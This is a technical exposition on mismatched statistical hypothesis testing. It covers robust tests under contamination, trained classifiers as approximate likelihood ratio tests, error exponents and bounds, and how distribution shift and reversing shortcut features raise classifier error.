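Protecting a test against 1% contamination requires about 3% more observations when the data are clean, and protecting it against 10% requires about 22% more. The extra 3% is easy to justify, because a single type of outlier can reduce the exponent of an unclipped test to zero. As the contamination level ε grows, the guaranteed exponent falls much faster than the exponent on clean data, because the hypotheses themselves become harder to separate. At ε ≈ 0.28 the neighbourhoods meet and the guaranteed exponent is zero.

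Enlarging the neighbourhood also does not fix a wrong statistic. In the example with two correlated measurements, the true distributions are 0.83 nats from the assumed ones. Relative entropy neighbourhoods around the assumed pair already overlap at a radius of 0.125, so no minimax test exists at the radius needed. However, a test that included the correlation would separate the true pair more easily than the user expects. A neighbourhood that treats all directions alike cannot represent an error that both hypotheses share.

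In info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the user states the worst acceptable performance instead of choosing a radius in advance. The user then calculates how large a model error each design can tolerate before it falls short. This approach suits failure detection because an operator can often say how many false alarms are acceptable but not how wrong the model might be.

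Suppose the Gaussian distributions with means 0 and 1 describe sensor readings from a healthy and a failing machine, and each check uses 20 readings. If the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of checks, the ordinary test tolerates about 0.2% contamination and the test clipped at ±1.58 tolerates about 4%. If the operator accepts false alarms in only 1.3% of checks, the ordinary test just meets the limit without contamination, but the clipped test exceeds it. The better test therefore depends on the false alarm limit, and an operator who requires nearly the best performance on uncontaminated data must accept almost no robustness.

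The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory, arguing that it is itself a worst-case analysis centred on the assumed model. In the machine example, the calculation shows that the clipped test can withstand 4% contamination, but the operator still has to judge whether the real sensor stays below that level. The result also applies only to the kind of error the neighbourhood describes. If the sensor reads 0.5 too high on every measurement, both tests raise false alarms at least half the time.

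## A trained classifier as an approximate likelihood ratio test

Unlike the tests described so far, most classifiers in machine learning contain no explicit distributions. Training adjusts a function until its output separates labelled examples of two classes, and the classifier decides by comparing that output with a threshold. With the usual loss function, however, the output estimates a log-likelihood ratio, so the theory of mismatched tests may apply to the classifier.

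### What logistic loss estimates

Suppose that a share π0 of the training examples comes from P0 and a share π1 from P1. The model computes a score f(x) for each input x. Logistic loss, also called binary cross-entropy, is log(1 + exp(−f(x))) for an example from P1 and log(1 + exp(f(x))) for an example from P0. With unlimited data, input x contributes

π1 P1(x) log(1 + exp(−f(x))) + π0 P0(x) log(1 + exp(f(x)))

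to the average loss. This expression is convex in f(x), and its derivative is zero when exp(f(x)) equals π1P1(x)/(π0P0(x)). The ideal score is therefore

f*(x) = log(P1(x)/P0(x)) + log(π1/π0)

The first term is the log-likelihood ratio, and the second is a constant, the log prior odds of the training set. Training a classifier doesn't require separate models of P0 and P1, which can prevent some errors. In the earlier example with two correlated measurements, assuming independence gave the wrong statistic, x1 − 0.5. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, can represent the true log-likelihood ratio (x1 − 0.9x2 − 0.5)/0.19 exactly, and finds it if the training set is balanced and large enough.

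In *Network Classifiers Based on Social Learning* (2020), each agent in a network trains a classifier with logistic loss and uses its output as an approximate log-likelihood ratio. The network adds up these ratios over time and across agents. *Non-Asymptotic Performance of Social Machine Learning Under Limited Data* (2023) notes that when the priors are equal, the log odds are the log-likelihood ratio, which the agents must learn because they do not know the likelihoods.

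*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) also describes neural classifiers as binary hypothesis tests. It relates the type II error a network can achieve to the divergence between the classes in its learned representation. Its main stated shortcoming is that ordinary loss functions usually reduce both types of error at once.

### Prior odds that accumulate

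For a single decision, the constant log(π1/π0) is useful if the two classes occur in the same proportions in deployment as in the training set, because choosing P1 when the score is positive then minimises the average error. If the system instead adds the scores of n observations from one source, the sum includes the constant n times, although the prior odds should count only once.

Suppose the training set for P0 = Bern(0.1) and P1 = Bern(0.8) has four examples from P0 for every one from P1. Each 1 then adds 0.693 to the ideal sum instead of 2.079, and each 0 subtracts 2.890 instead of 1.504. The sum is positive only when more than 80.7% of the observations are ones, but P1 produces 80% on average. With 20 observations, the type II error is 0.59, compared with 0.00010 if the prior odds were counted once instead of once per observation.

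The drift under P1 is D(P1‖P0) − log 4 ≈ −0.024, so the type II error tends to one. This happens whenever examples from P0 outnumber those from P1 by more than exp(1.363) ≈ 3.9 to one. At nine to one, even an observation of 1 has a negative score, so the system never chooses P1.

The remedy is to subtract log(π1/π0) from each score or to train on balanced classes. With a fixed number of observations, moving the threshold works equally well.

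### Other errors in the learned score

Finite data can make the scores too large. If some weighted sum of the inputs separates the training classes perfectly, scaling up those weights always lowers the logistic regression loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Doubling every score does not change decisions at threshold zero, but it makes a sequential test reach its boundaries too soon. The root s from Wald's identity falls from 1 to ½, which raises the type I error bound of a test designed for 0.1% to 3.2%.

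A restricted model may be unable to represent the true ratio. A statistical model is misspecified if it cannot represent the distribution that produces the data. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) notes that models are likely to be well specified in very few situations. For two Gaussians with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, the log-likelihood ratio is 0.375x² − 0.693. The best linear score for balanced classes is zero everywhere, because both classes are symmetric about the same mean. Even unlimited data cannot improve this score, but adding an x² term allows the model to learn the true ratio.

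Imperfect optimisation adds a further error. Training may stop before it reaches the minimum, and networks that start from different random weights can end with different scores.

### The premises of the identification

Treating a trained system as a mismatched likelihood ratio test assumes that the system compares a learned statistic with a threshold, that this statistic approximates a log-likelihood ratio, that repeated observations are independent, and that the mismatch stays fixed while the system is in use.

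A classifier with a thousand classes picks the one with the highest score instead of comparing one number with a threshold. The theory still applies to each pair of classes. An error requires at least one wrong class to outscore the right one, so when scores add up over many observations, the pair with the smallest error exponent determines how fast the overall error probability decays. This reduction to pairs doesn't cover a system that generates text, where each output becomes part of the next input.

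A classifier can decide well even if its score is far from the log-likelihood ratio, because each decision depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls. The formulas for the mismatched exponents still apply to such a score, because almost any score t(x) is the log-likelihood ratio of some pair of distributions. If t takes both positive and negative values, there is a distribution P̂0 under which exp(t) has average 1, and P̂1 = P̂0 exp(t) is then also a distribution. But if t is a poor estimate of the true ratio, results that depend on the assumed pair being close to the true one no longer hold, including the square-root law and the rules for setting thresholds in advance.

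Observations are often dependent in practice, because successive video frames share a background and repeated scans come from the same patient. Suppose each score is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 0 or 1, and the system compares the average with 0.5. With 20 independent scores, the error is 0.013. If each pair of scores has correlation 0.1, the error rises to 0.095, and adding more scores cannot reduce it below about 0.057, so the error exponent is zero. If the dependence fades quickly enough with time, the error can still shrink exponentially, but the exponent must be calculated for whole sequences instead of single observations.

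The mismatch may also change as the population changes or as engineers retrain the model. *Non-Asymptotic Performance of Social Machine Learning Under Limited Data* assumes that the same distributions apply in training and prediction. Mismatched testing allows them to differ, as long as the difference is constant. If the difference changes, the exponential bound on the type I error still holds for independent observations, but the single term log Z0(λ) is replaced by the average of the corresponding terms for the separate observations. A bound for future data then requires a forecast of how the distributions will change.

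### Exponents for a fixed network

Braca, Millefiori and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Based on Machine Learning*, calculate error exponents without requiring the learned statistic to be close to the true log-likelihood ratio. They hold the network and its training set fixed, and let the amount of data in each test grow. In the simplest case, the system averages the score t(x) over n independent observations and chooses P1 if the average is at least γ. Let

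φ0(u) = log of the average of exp(u t(x)) under P0

φ1(u) = log of the average of exp(u t(x)) under P1

These are the logarithms of the score's moment-generating functions. When γ lies between the average scores under P0 and P1, Cramér's theorem, a standard result on averages of independent variables, gives the two error exponents:

I0(γ) = max [uγ − φ0(u)] and I1(γ) = max [uγ − φ1(u)], over all real u

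If t(x) is log(P̂1(x)/P̂0(x)), these are the dual formulas for a mismatched test. Braca and colleagues compare their statistic with the true log-likelihood ratio but do not describe it in terms of assumed distributions, so the link to mismatched testing is an inference from the mathematics.

To estimate the exponents, Braca and colleagues use a characterisation set, a body of labelled examples similar to a validation set. They replace each average with a sample mean:

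φ̂0(u) = log [(1/m) Σ exp(u t(zj))]

where z1, …, zm are the examples from P0. This requires no assumed distributions, because the examples already follow the true ones. For the same reason, the examples must resemble the data met in use. If they come from a different population, the calculation gives the exponents for that population.

Braca and colleagues allow the characterisation set to overlap the training set. They prove that the sample means still converge, but the proof assumes a fixed, finite set of possible network weights and a growing number of examples. A large network trained on limited data can fit its training examples much better than new ones, so exponents estimated from its training scores may be too large. Estimating them from held-out examples avoids this bias.

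The probability of rare high scores is hard to estimate even with held-out data. If every example from P0 scores below γ, the estimated type I exponent is infinite, because uγ − φ̂0(u) grows without limit as u increases. Braca and colleagues acknowledge that the direct estimate can be inaccurate when the sample is too small. As an alternative, they draw synthetic data from a tilted distribution, in which errors are common. Unlike the direct method, this requires some knowledge of the input distribution or a model that can generate realistic inputs.

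They also estimate the factor in front of the exponential. For the type I error it is 1/(u√(2πnφ0″(u))), where u is the value that gives the maximum and φ0″ is the second derivative of φ0. In the Gaussian example with means 0 and 1 and 20 observations, the exponential alone gives an error of 0.082. Including the factor gives 0.0146, close to the exact value of 0.0127.

In simulations, Braca and colleagues compared small neural networks with the exact likelihood ratio test. One task was to detect a shift of 0.05 in Laplace-distributed data with scale 1, where each observation provides only about 0.0012 nats of evidence. A network trained on 10,000 examples had exponents closer to the optimum than one trained on 1,000. In a Gaussian task with shifts of 0.25 or 0.35, the learned and exact tests performed equally well. The learned scores differed noticeably from the true ratio for large observations,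 but these were rare, so the difference had little effect on these error rates. It could matter for outliers.

### Handwritten digits

In *Large Deviations for Classification Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, Braca, Millefiori and colleagues (2023) applied the method to MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each test used a sequence of n images, which were either all zeros or all drawn at random from the digits 1 to 9. The network had one hidden layer of eight units and was trained with binary cross-entropy loss. The test averaged the network's scores over the sequence.

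The average score was about −15 for zeros and 20 for other digits, though both values varied considerably between training runs. For thresholds between these two values, the observed error rates fell with n roughly as predicted. The large-deviations approximation was closer to the observed rates than one that treated the average score as Gaussian. Networks trained for more epochs (passes through the training data) had higher exponents on average.

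The experiment is a better test of the formula than of performance on new images. Braca and colleagues counted errors on the whole collection, 6,903 zeros and 63,097 other digits, and about 86% of these images came from the training set. Longer sequences also left fewer cases to count. At n = 10, the zeros make only 690 separate sequences, too few to check error rates much below 1%.

The scores need not be accurate log-likelihood ratios. For the true ratio, the average of exp(t) over zeros would be 1. One zero with a score of 20 among the 6,903 would raise this average to about 70,000. If such overconfidence only stretches the scale of the scores, it does not change the exponents. Class imbalance also has little effect here. Without rebalancing, it would add log(54,077/5,923) ≈ 2.2 to each ideal score, which is small compared with the gap between −15 and 20.

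The type II exponent applies to random mixtures of the nine other digits. A sequence of only sixes, for instance, has its own average score and its own exponent, which could be lower.

### Ships on radar

The 2022 study also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, to decide whether a binary image of 500 by 500 pixels contained a target of unknown position, shape and size. The pixels in these images are not independent observations with a known arrangement. Each pixel was 1 with probability 0.9 inside a target and 0.1 elsewhere. The training set had 76,800 synthetic images, divided equally among images with no target, an ellipse or a rectangle. The learned statistic was the log ratio of the network's two class probabilities.

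In this experiment, n is the number of pixels the target covers. The score of an empty image doesn't depend on n, so only the miss probability has an exponent. Braca and colleagues set the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the scores on empty images, for false alarm rates of 30%, 7.5% and 0.5%. Setting it this way also removes the effect of training on twice as many images with a target as without. With circular targets, the estimated curves matched the miss rates in 100,000 simulated cases more closely as n grew.

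They then changed the pixel probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 without retraining. The network missed more targets, but its miss rate still fell as targets grew. This mismatch is fairly mild because, if the target's position were known, each pixel's true log ratio would change from ±log 9 to ±log 4, which scales all the evidence by the same factor. The problem also becomes harder for any detector, because the relative entropy between target and background pixels falls from 1.76 to 0.83 nats.

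The final test used three recordings from a maritime radar in the Gulf of La Spezia, Italy. They showed a container ship (788 pixels), a tugboat (446 pixels) and a passenger ship (250 pixels). The network detected all three, although it had trained only on synthetic images. In each case, the scores were approximately Gaussian over 1,000 repetitions.

This is evidence that the network can recognise real ship outlines, but weak evidence about error rates in operation. After removing persistent clutter (unwanted radar echoes), Braca and colleagues found so few false alarms that they added synthetic ones with probability 0.1, the same as in training. The variation between repetitions therefore came from the training model rather than from real conditions at sea.

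### When training data are limited

Once training ends, more test data cannot correct a learned score that favours the wrong hypothesis on average. In *On the Inconsistency of Estimation with Uncertain Models* (2024), Uribe, Hare and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a system has M training examples from each of two Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and unknown means. The system must decide which distribution fits a long series of new observations. Because the means are uncertain, it uses a surrogate likelihood that averages over their plausible values. They prove that for any finite M, the system has a positive probability of favouring the wrong hypothesis however many new observations it receives.

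Suppose the true means are 0 and 1, the new data have mean 0, and the averages of the training samples are m0 and m1. For a classifier that simply uses m0 and m1 as the means, the total log ratio in favour of the second hypothesis after n observations is approximately

n(m0² − m1²)/2

If m1 happens to be closer to zero than m0, this total grows in the wrong direction. Integrating over the unknown means shows that the total for the surrogate likelihood instead converges to

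M(m0² − m1²)/2

The surrogate is wrong in the same cases, but its evidence never exceeds roughly what M observations would provide. This is because the surrogate also learns from the new data. Its estimates under both hypotheses move towards the average of the new observations, so later ones hardly distinguish between them. (The paper's Lemma 1 includes additional random variation from the new data. Its proof adds up the expected steps but omits the deviations from them, which cancel this variation in the limit.)

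The probability of a lasting error falls quickly as M grows, from about 36% with one training example from each distribution to 11% with five, 2.5% with ten and 0.16% with twenty. At M = 1,000, the number Uribe and colleagues used in their simulations, it is about 10⁻¹¹⁰. A lasting error is therefore most likely when examples are scarce or the hypotheses are very similar. These figures assume that the training examples come from the right distributions.

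### Bounds for a single decision

Error exponents describe repeated observations, but many classifiers see each case only once. A bound on the excess error, meaning the classifier's error minus the lowest possible error, does not require repetition or independence. Let p(c, x) be the true joint probability of class c and input x, and let q(c, x) be the assumed one. For a given x, let a be the class with the highest true probability and b the class that the classifier chooses. Choosing b instead of a adds p(a, x) − p(b, x) to the error. Since q(b, x) is at least q(a, x),

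p(a, x) − p(b, x) ≤ [p(a, x) − q(a, x)] + [q(b, x) − p(b, x)] ≤ Σ |p(c, x) − q(c, x)|

where the sum runs over all classes. Adding up over all inputs gives

excess error ≤ Σ |p(c, x) − q(c, x)|, summed over all c and x

Yang, Eminyan and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Statistical Bounds for Classification Error Mismatches with Constrained Bayes Error*, credit this bound to earlier work by their coauthor Hermann Ney. No smaller multiple of the sum would be a valid bound. For example, if the true class is always the first, but the model gives it a probability just under one half and gives the second class just over one half, the excess error is 1 and the sum is about 1.

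The bound can be loose when a classifier assumes the wrong class frequencies. Suppose a classifier has exact models of two classes, Bern(0.1) and Bern(0.8), but assumes that the first is nine times as common as the second, when they are equally common. With one observation, it always chooses the first class and is wrong half the time. The best rule is wrong 15% of the time, so the excess error is 35 percentage points, compared with a bound of 80.

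Ney, Ralf Schlüter and others also derived bounds in terms of relative entropy. If the excess error is Δ, then

D(p‖q) ≥ B(Δ), where B(Δ) = ½[(1 + Δ) log(1 + Δ) + (1 − Δ) log(1 − Δ)]

B(Δ) is the relative entropy from a coin with probabilities (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2 to a fair coin. In the worst case, the two classes have these probabilities at every input, while the model assigns them nearly equal probabilities, with slightly more to the less likely class. For small Δ, B(Δ) is about Δ²/2, so the excess error can be as large as about √(2D(p‖q)).

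Such near-ties are impossible on most inputs if the best classifier rarely makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues use this to improve the bound when the lowest possible error is at most t. For Δ below 1 − 2t, they prove that

D(p‖q) ≥ (Δ + 2t) B(Δ/(Δ + 2t))

The table shows the largest excess error that each version allows.

| Relative entropy D(p‖q) | No limit on lowest error | Lowest error at most 1% | Lowest error zero |
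|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.5% | 0.7% | 0.14% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 18% | 14% |

When the lowest error is zero, the bound becomes D(p‖q)/log 2, which is linear in the relative entropy. Classes that are easy to separate therefore tolerate much more mismatch than the general square-root bound suggests.

Yang, Eminyan and colleagues (2025), in *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning*, connect the bound to training. Relative entropy equals the cross-entropy between p and q minus the entropy of p, which doesn't depend on the model. Lowering the cross-entropy on new data therefore lowers an upper bound on the classification error. Training loss can approximate this cross-entropy only when there are enough data. They also replace the refined bound with a straight line. At t = 1%, the line allows an excess error of 19% instead of 18%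 when D(p‖q) = 0.1, but 6.2% instead of 3.1% when D(p‖q) = 0.01.

The 2025 paper extends the result to sequences, with speech recognition as the main example. Its bound on the average error per position depends on the relative entropy of the whole sequence, which usually grows with length. The bound can therefore become too loose to be useful for long sequences, even when the error at each position stays the same.

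## Training on one distribution and deploying on another

A classifier's score reflects its training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of that data and the distribution of the data the classifier is used on. Its effect on the errors depends on how it changes the test. Some shifts require only a new threshold, others make the statistic wrong, and the most harmful reverse the sign of the drift.

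### How a shift changes the test

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes subpopulation shift, a change in how common the classes are, from mechanism shift, a change in the features within a class.

Suppose an observation has two independent features, x1 and x2, each with variance 1. In training, the class means are (−0.5, −1) under P0 and (0.5, 1) under P1, so they differ by (1, 2). The log-likelihood ratio is x1 + 2x2. If the classes are equally common, the best rule chooses P1 when this score is positive, and it is wrong 13% of the time.

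A change in class frequencies leaves P0 and P1 unchanged, so the trained rule's type I and type II error rates stay the same and only their weights in the average error change. If P1 makes up just 5% of cases in use, the trained rule is still wrong 13% of the time, while always choosing P0 would be wrong only 5% of the time. Raising the threshold from 0 to log 19 ≈ 2.94 lowers the average error to 3.6%. The new rule misses 58% of the P1 cases but raises fewer false alarms among the far more numerous P0 cases.

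A new threshold can also correct for some changes within a class. If a new sensor reads x1 one unit too high under both hypotheses, every score rises by 1, and raising the threshold by 1 restores the original error rates. But if x2 stops depending on the class, the weights are wrong. The trained rule's error rises to 41%, while a rule using only x1 would have an error of 31%.

The association between a feature and the class can also reverse. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives the example of a model trained on data in which gender and hair colour were correlated. When the test data had the opposite correlation, the model's predictions reversed too.

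Researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts the class in the training data but is not causally related to the class, and a model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes shortcuts as common across machine learning benchmarks. Its examples include image textures, backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data.

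### A shortcut that reverses

Suppose x2 is a shortcut, and in deployment the class means are (−0.5, 1) under P0 and (0.5, −1) under P1. The means differ by (1, −2), but the trained rule still computes x1 + 2x2. Under P1, the average score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, compared with 2.5 in training. The standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24 in both settings. The error is the probability that the normally distributed score falls below zero, which is about 75%.

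Averaging the scores of ten observations from one class raises the error to about 98%. The mean is still −1.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.71. The rule is right on a quarter of single observations only because noise sometimes outweighs the negative mean, and averaging reduces that noise without changing the mean. Under training conditions, averaging ten observations would have cut the error from 13% to 0.02%.

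More evidence also makes the classifier more confident. The ten scores add up to about −15 under P1, or odds of three million to one in favour of the wrong class.

The table shows milder changes. The first column is the difference between the class means of x2, and the drift is this difference plus 0.5.

| Difference in x2 | Drift | Error, one observation | Error, ten observations |
|---|---|---|---|
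| 2 (as in training) | 2.5 | 13% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 41% | 24% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| −2 | −1.5 | 75% | 98% |

The shortcut can weaken, disappear or even reverse slightly without making additional evidence harmful. In the last two rows, the average score is higher under P0 than under P1, so no threshold makes both errors vanish. Retraining on data from the new setting would change the score to x1 − 2x2 and restore the original 13%.

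A rule that uses only x1 has the same error in every row, 31% with one observation and 5.7% with ten. It is much safer if the shortcut may reverse, but much less accurate if the training association holds.

The classifier in this example relies on x2 because x2 is the more informative feature in training. Classifiers can also rely on spurious features when doing so helps less. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows that spurious correlations can create geometric and statistical skews in a training set, and that either skew leads gradient descent to use the spurious feature even in simple tasks. Mismatched testing takes the learned statistic as given, so it cannot explain why training produces this reliance.

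### Classes that lie near subspaces

In *Mismatch in the Classification of Linear Subspaces*, Sokolić, Renna and colleagues (2015) derived conditions under which a classifier with inaccurate class models still becomes reliable. In their setting, the data from each class lie near a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, as images of one face under different lighting approximately do. Each signal has a Gaussian distribution on its subspace, and noise of variance σ² affects every direction. The classifier has only estimates of the subspaces and of the signal variances within them.

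Sokolić and colleagues apply the exponential bound for mismatched tests to each pair of classes to determine whether the error goes to zero as the noise does or stays above a positive error floor.

In the simplest case, two classes each lie along a line in the plane, class 1 at 90° and class 2 at 45°. The classifier has the right line for class 2 but the wrong one for class 1. When the noise is low, it assigns each point to the nearer of its two assumed lines. If it assumes that class 1 lies at 120°, the true class 1 signals are 30° from the assumed class 1 line and 45° from the class 2 line, so the error vanishes. If it assumes 150°, they are 60° from the assumed class 1 line and still 45° from the class 2 line, so the classifier assigns nearly all of them to class 2. Reducing the noise then makes the wrong decision more certain, as adding observations does in the shortcut example.

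In higher dimensions, the assumed subspaces of two classes may overlap. Each class's directions outside the overlap form its distinctive part. The error vanishes if, for every pair of classes, each true signal has a longer projection on its own class's distinctive part than on the rival's, or no projection on either. If the assumed subspaces have equal dimensions, at least some signals from each class must also project on their own distinctive part.

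In one four-dimensional example, class 1 varies in coordinates 1, 2 and 3, and class 2 in coordinates 2, 3 and 4. A classifier assumes that class 1 varies only in coordinates 1 and 2, and class 2 only in coordinates 2 and 3. It therefore treats variation in coordinate 3 as evidence for class 2, although class 1 also varies there. With equal signal variances and equally common classes, a direct calculation gives an error floor of 25%. If the classifier instead assumes that class 2 varies only in coordinates 2 and 4, the error vanishes.

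Both models of class 2 omit one coordinate, so the size of the mismatch alone does not determine whether there is an error floor. Sokolić and colleagues compared their bound with an earlier one based on the divergence between the true and assumed distributions. The earlier bound predicts an error floor in both cases and does not account for how the assumed models of different classes relate.

Leaving out coordinates can still slow the decline in error as noise falls. In a six-dimensional example, each class varies in three coordinates of its own. Once the noise is low enough, a hundredfold reduction in its variance cuts the error by a factor of about 10 if the classifier uses one of each class's coordinates, 100 if it uses two and 1,000 if it uses all three.

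Classes that are far apart tolerate more mismatch. If the assumed subspaces are rotated versions of the true ones, the error vanishes when

1 − δ > ε1 + ε2

where δ is the cosine of the smallest angle between the true subspaces, and εi measures the rotation of class i. For a rotation by an angle φ in the plane, ε is 2 sin(φ/2). When two lines are at right angles, this condition allows each assumed line to be off by up to 29°, and when they are 45° apart it allows 8.4°. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the exact limits are 45° and 22.5°.

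Sokolić and colleagues also tested their conditions on real data. In a video with three moving objects, the task was to assign tracked points to the right object. In both theory and experiment, classification was reliable only when the third object had at least 30 training points and the other two also had enough. On handwritten digits the error never reached zero, but the theory predicted reasonably well how many training images were needed for the error to reach its lowest level.

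In both experiments, the mismatch came from estimating the subspaces with too few examples. The training and test data came from the same collection, so the experiments support the conditions when the mismatch comes from estimation error but do not test them when the population changes. Applying the conditions to such a change requires knowing the true subspaces for the new population.

### A sequential test built on a classifier

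In *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) analysed shifted data directly. Their test uses a trained classifier to monitor a stream of observations, all from the same class, and stops only to reject the null hypothesis that the class is P0. If the null is true, the test should run forever with probability at least 1 − α. Otherwise, it should eventually stop.

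The test uses the classifier's predicted labels but not its scores. It works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against label 0. With two classes, the gambler bets a fraction λ of the current stake whenever label 1 has been the more frequent prediction so far. The stake is multiplied by 1 + λ if the next predicted label is 1 and by 1 − λ if it is 0. The test averages the stake over all λ between 0 and 1, and stops when this average reaches 1/α.

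The guarantee requires separability: for every class, the classifier must predict the correct label more often than any other. With two classes, it must be right more than half the time on each. Under the null, it then predicts label 0 more often than label 1, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α.

Under an alternative, the expected stopping time is at most of order

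log(1/(αΔ))/Δ²

where Δ is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of label 0. The same results hold for shifted data if the classifier remains separable on them, with Δ recalculated for the new distributions. Hsu and Shekhar prove that this is the case if, for every class, the relative entropy from the original label probabilities to the shifted ones is less than half the square of the smallest original gap between the correct label and any other. In the shortcut example, this allows a shift of 0.271 nats. The exact limit, at which the accuracy falls to 50%, is 0.303.

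Hsu and Shekhar's experiment on shifted data used two Gaussian classes and a small neural network. Moving the class means closer together in the test data reduced Δ from 0.97 to 0.83. The classifier remained separable, but the average stopping time increased, and the theoretical bound rose by a little more than a third. They also note that a shift can shorten the test if it moves the classes further apart.

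When the shortcut reverses, the classifier's accuracy falls to 25% in both classes, which breaks separability. The test then fails under both hypotheses. If P0 is true, the classifier predicts label 1 three times out of four, and at α = 0.1% the test typically raises a false alarm after about 65 observations. If P1 is true, the classifier predicts label 0 more often, and the probability that the test ever stops is at most 0.1%.

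Separability and positive drift agree in this example, but they can differ when a few scores are extreme. A faulty reading of 60 can reverse the sign of an average score, but it counts as only one label in Hsu and Shekhar's test.

### Better models that do worse on some patients

In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on new data. Researchers often take this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the pattern also holds within subsets of the new data.

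For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on images from four sources to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. They recorded each model's accuracy on held-out images from those sources and whether it correctly classified each of 71,433 new images from a fifth source. They then used an optimisation method called OODSelect to search for a subset of the new images on which models with higher accuracy on the original sources did worse. To avoid finding a pattern specific to the models used in the search, they measured the final correlation between the two accuracies on a separate group of models.

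The correlation between original and new accuracy was 0.86 across all the new images, but −0.60 in a selected subset of 55,000. Models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest area.

Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the search on other datasets, looking in each for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. These subsets contained 75% of the new X-rays, 25% and 40% of the tissue images from two hospitals in a tumour-detection dataset, and 6% of a set of object sketches.

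MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a coauthor of the study, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. This is a stronger claim than the study's selection criterion, which requires only a negative correlation. Under that criterion, better models tend to do worse on the subset, but the best model need not be the worst there. The range also covers all the datasets in the study, and the 6% comes from sketches rather than hospital data.

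The shortcut example can produce the same pattern. Suppose different models compute x1 + wx2 with different weights w, and the association between x2 and the class is reversed in 10% of the new cases.

| Weight w | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on reversed cases | Accuracy on all new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 81.4% | 50.0% | 78.3% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 36.2% | 80.6% |
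| 2 | 86.8% | 25.1% | 80.7% |

Training accuracy and overall accuracy on the new data rise together, while accuracy on the reversed cases falls. A user who looked only at the overall figures would choose the model that does worst on the reversed cases.

Collecting more evidence per case can hide the problem further. Suppose the association is reversed for 10% of patients. With ten independent observations per patient instead of one, the average error of the model with w = 2 falls from 19% to 10%, but its error for the reversed patients rises from 75% to 98%.

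The match with the hospital data is only qualitative. A negative correlation does not establish that the drift is negative. Between the first two rows of the table, accuracy on the reversed cases falls from 69% to 50%, but no lower. The X-ray models may likewise become less accurate on the subset and still be right more than half the time.

The correlation could also have other causes. Different thresholds in the better models are unlikely to be the main one, because they would make those models do worse mainly on one class, and images without abnormalities made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the full set. Wrong labels are another possibility, since a better model may give the right answer for a mislabelled image and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation near zero for the images that models misclassified most often, which suggests that general difficulty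 is not the cause. That comparison does not fully exclude wrong labels, because a mislabelled image that only the better models get right would be marked wrong for too few models to be in that group.

### What could have been predicted

Mismatched testing explains why a model can improve on one population and get worse on another, and why more evidence may not help. The drift is an average over the true distributions, so predicting a particular failure requires information about the new population. Training data alone can't show that x2 will reverse.

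Unlabelled data from the new setting would show that something has changed. In the shortcut example, the correlation between x1 and x2, pooled over both classes, is 0.32 in training and −0.32 in use. However, the unlabelled data would look the same if x1 had reversed instead of x2. The trained rule would then be wrong 25% of the time instead of 75%, and averaging ten observations would reduce its error to 1.7% instead of raising it to 98%. Without labels or other knowledge about the features, a user cannot tell these two cases apart.

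The classifier's confidence is not a reliable guide either. When the shortcut reverses, the average absolute score on a single observation falls only from 2.8 to 2.2. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) also warn that a model can be very confident on inputs far from its training data. Their paper, *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, treats detecting misclassified inputs as a binary hypothesis test.

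A small labelled sample can be enough to detect negative drift if the whole population has shifted. With 20 labelled cases, the average score in favour of the true class would be about −1.5 with a standard error of 0.5, which is strong evidence that the drift is negative. But if the association is reversed for only 10% of patients, a random sample of 20 would contain about two of them, and the sample average would usually be positive. The user would need to know which patients to examine separately. OODSelect can help find them, but it needs labelled data from the new hospital and hundreds or thousands of trained models.

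Small subgroups also make it hard to check whether a correction has worked. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores of models corrected for shortcuts substantially overestimated their performance on test data. According to the study, a search over many settings can select a model that classifies two minority examples correctly by chance. For instance, if 50 candidate models each have an accuracy of 25% on the minority and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets both examples right is 96%.

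### When different training data are better

A mismatch between training and test data usually reduces accuracy, but matching them is not always the best way to train. Earlier studies found cases in which a fixed learning method did better with training data from a different distribution, though a better method might have removed that advantage. In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) therefore allowed the learner to be the best efficient algorithm for each training distribution, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a power of the problem size.

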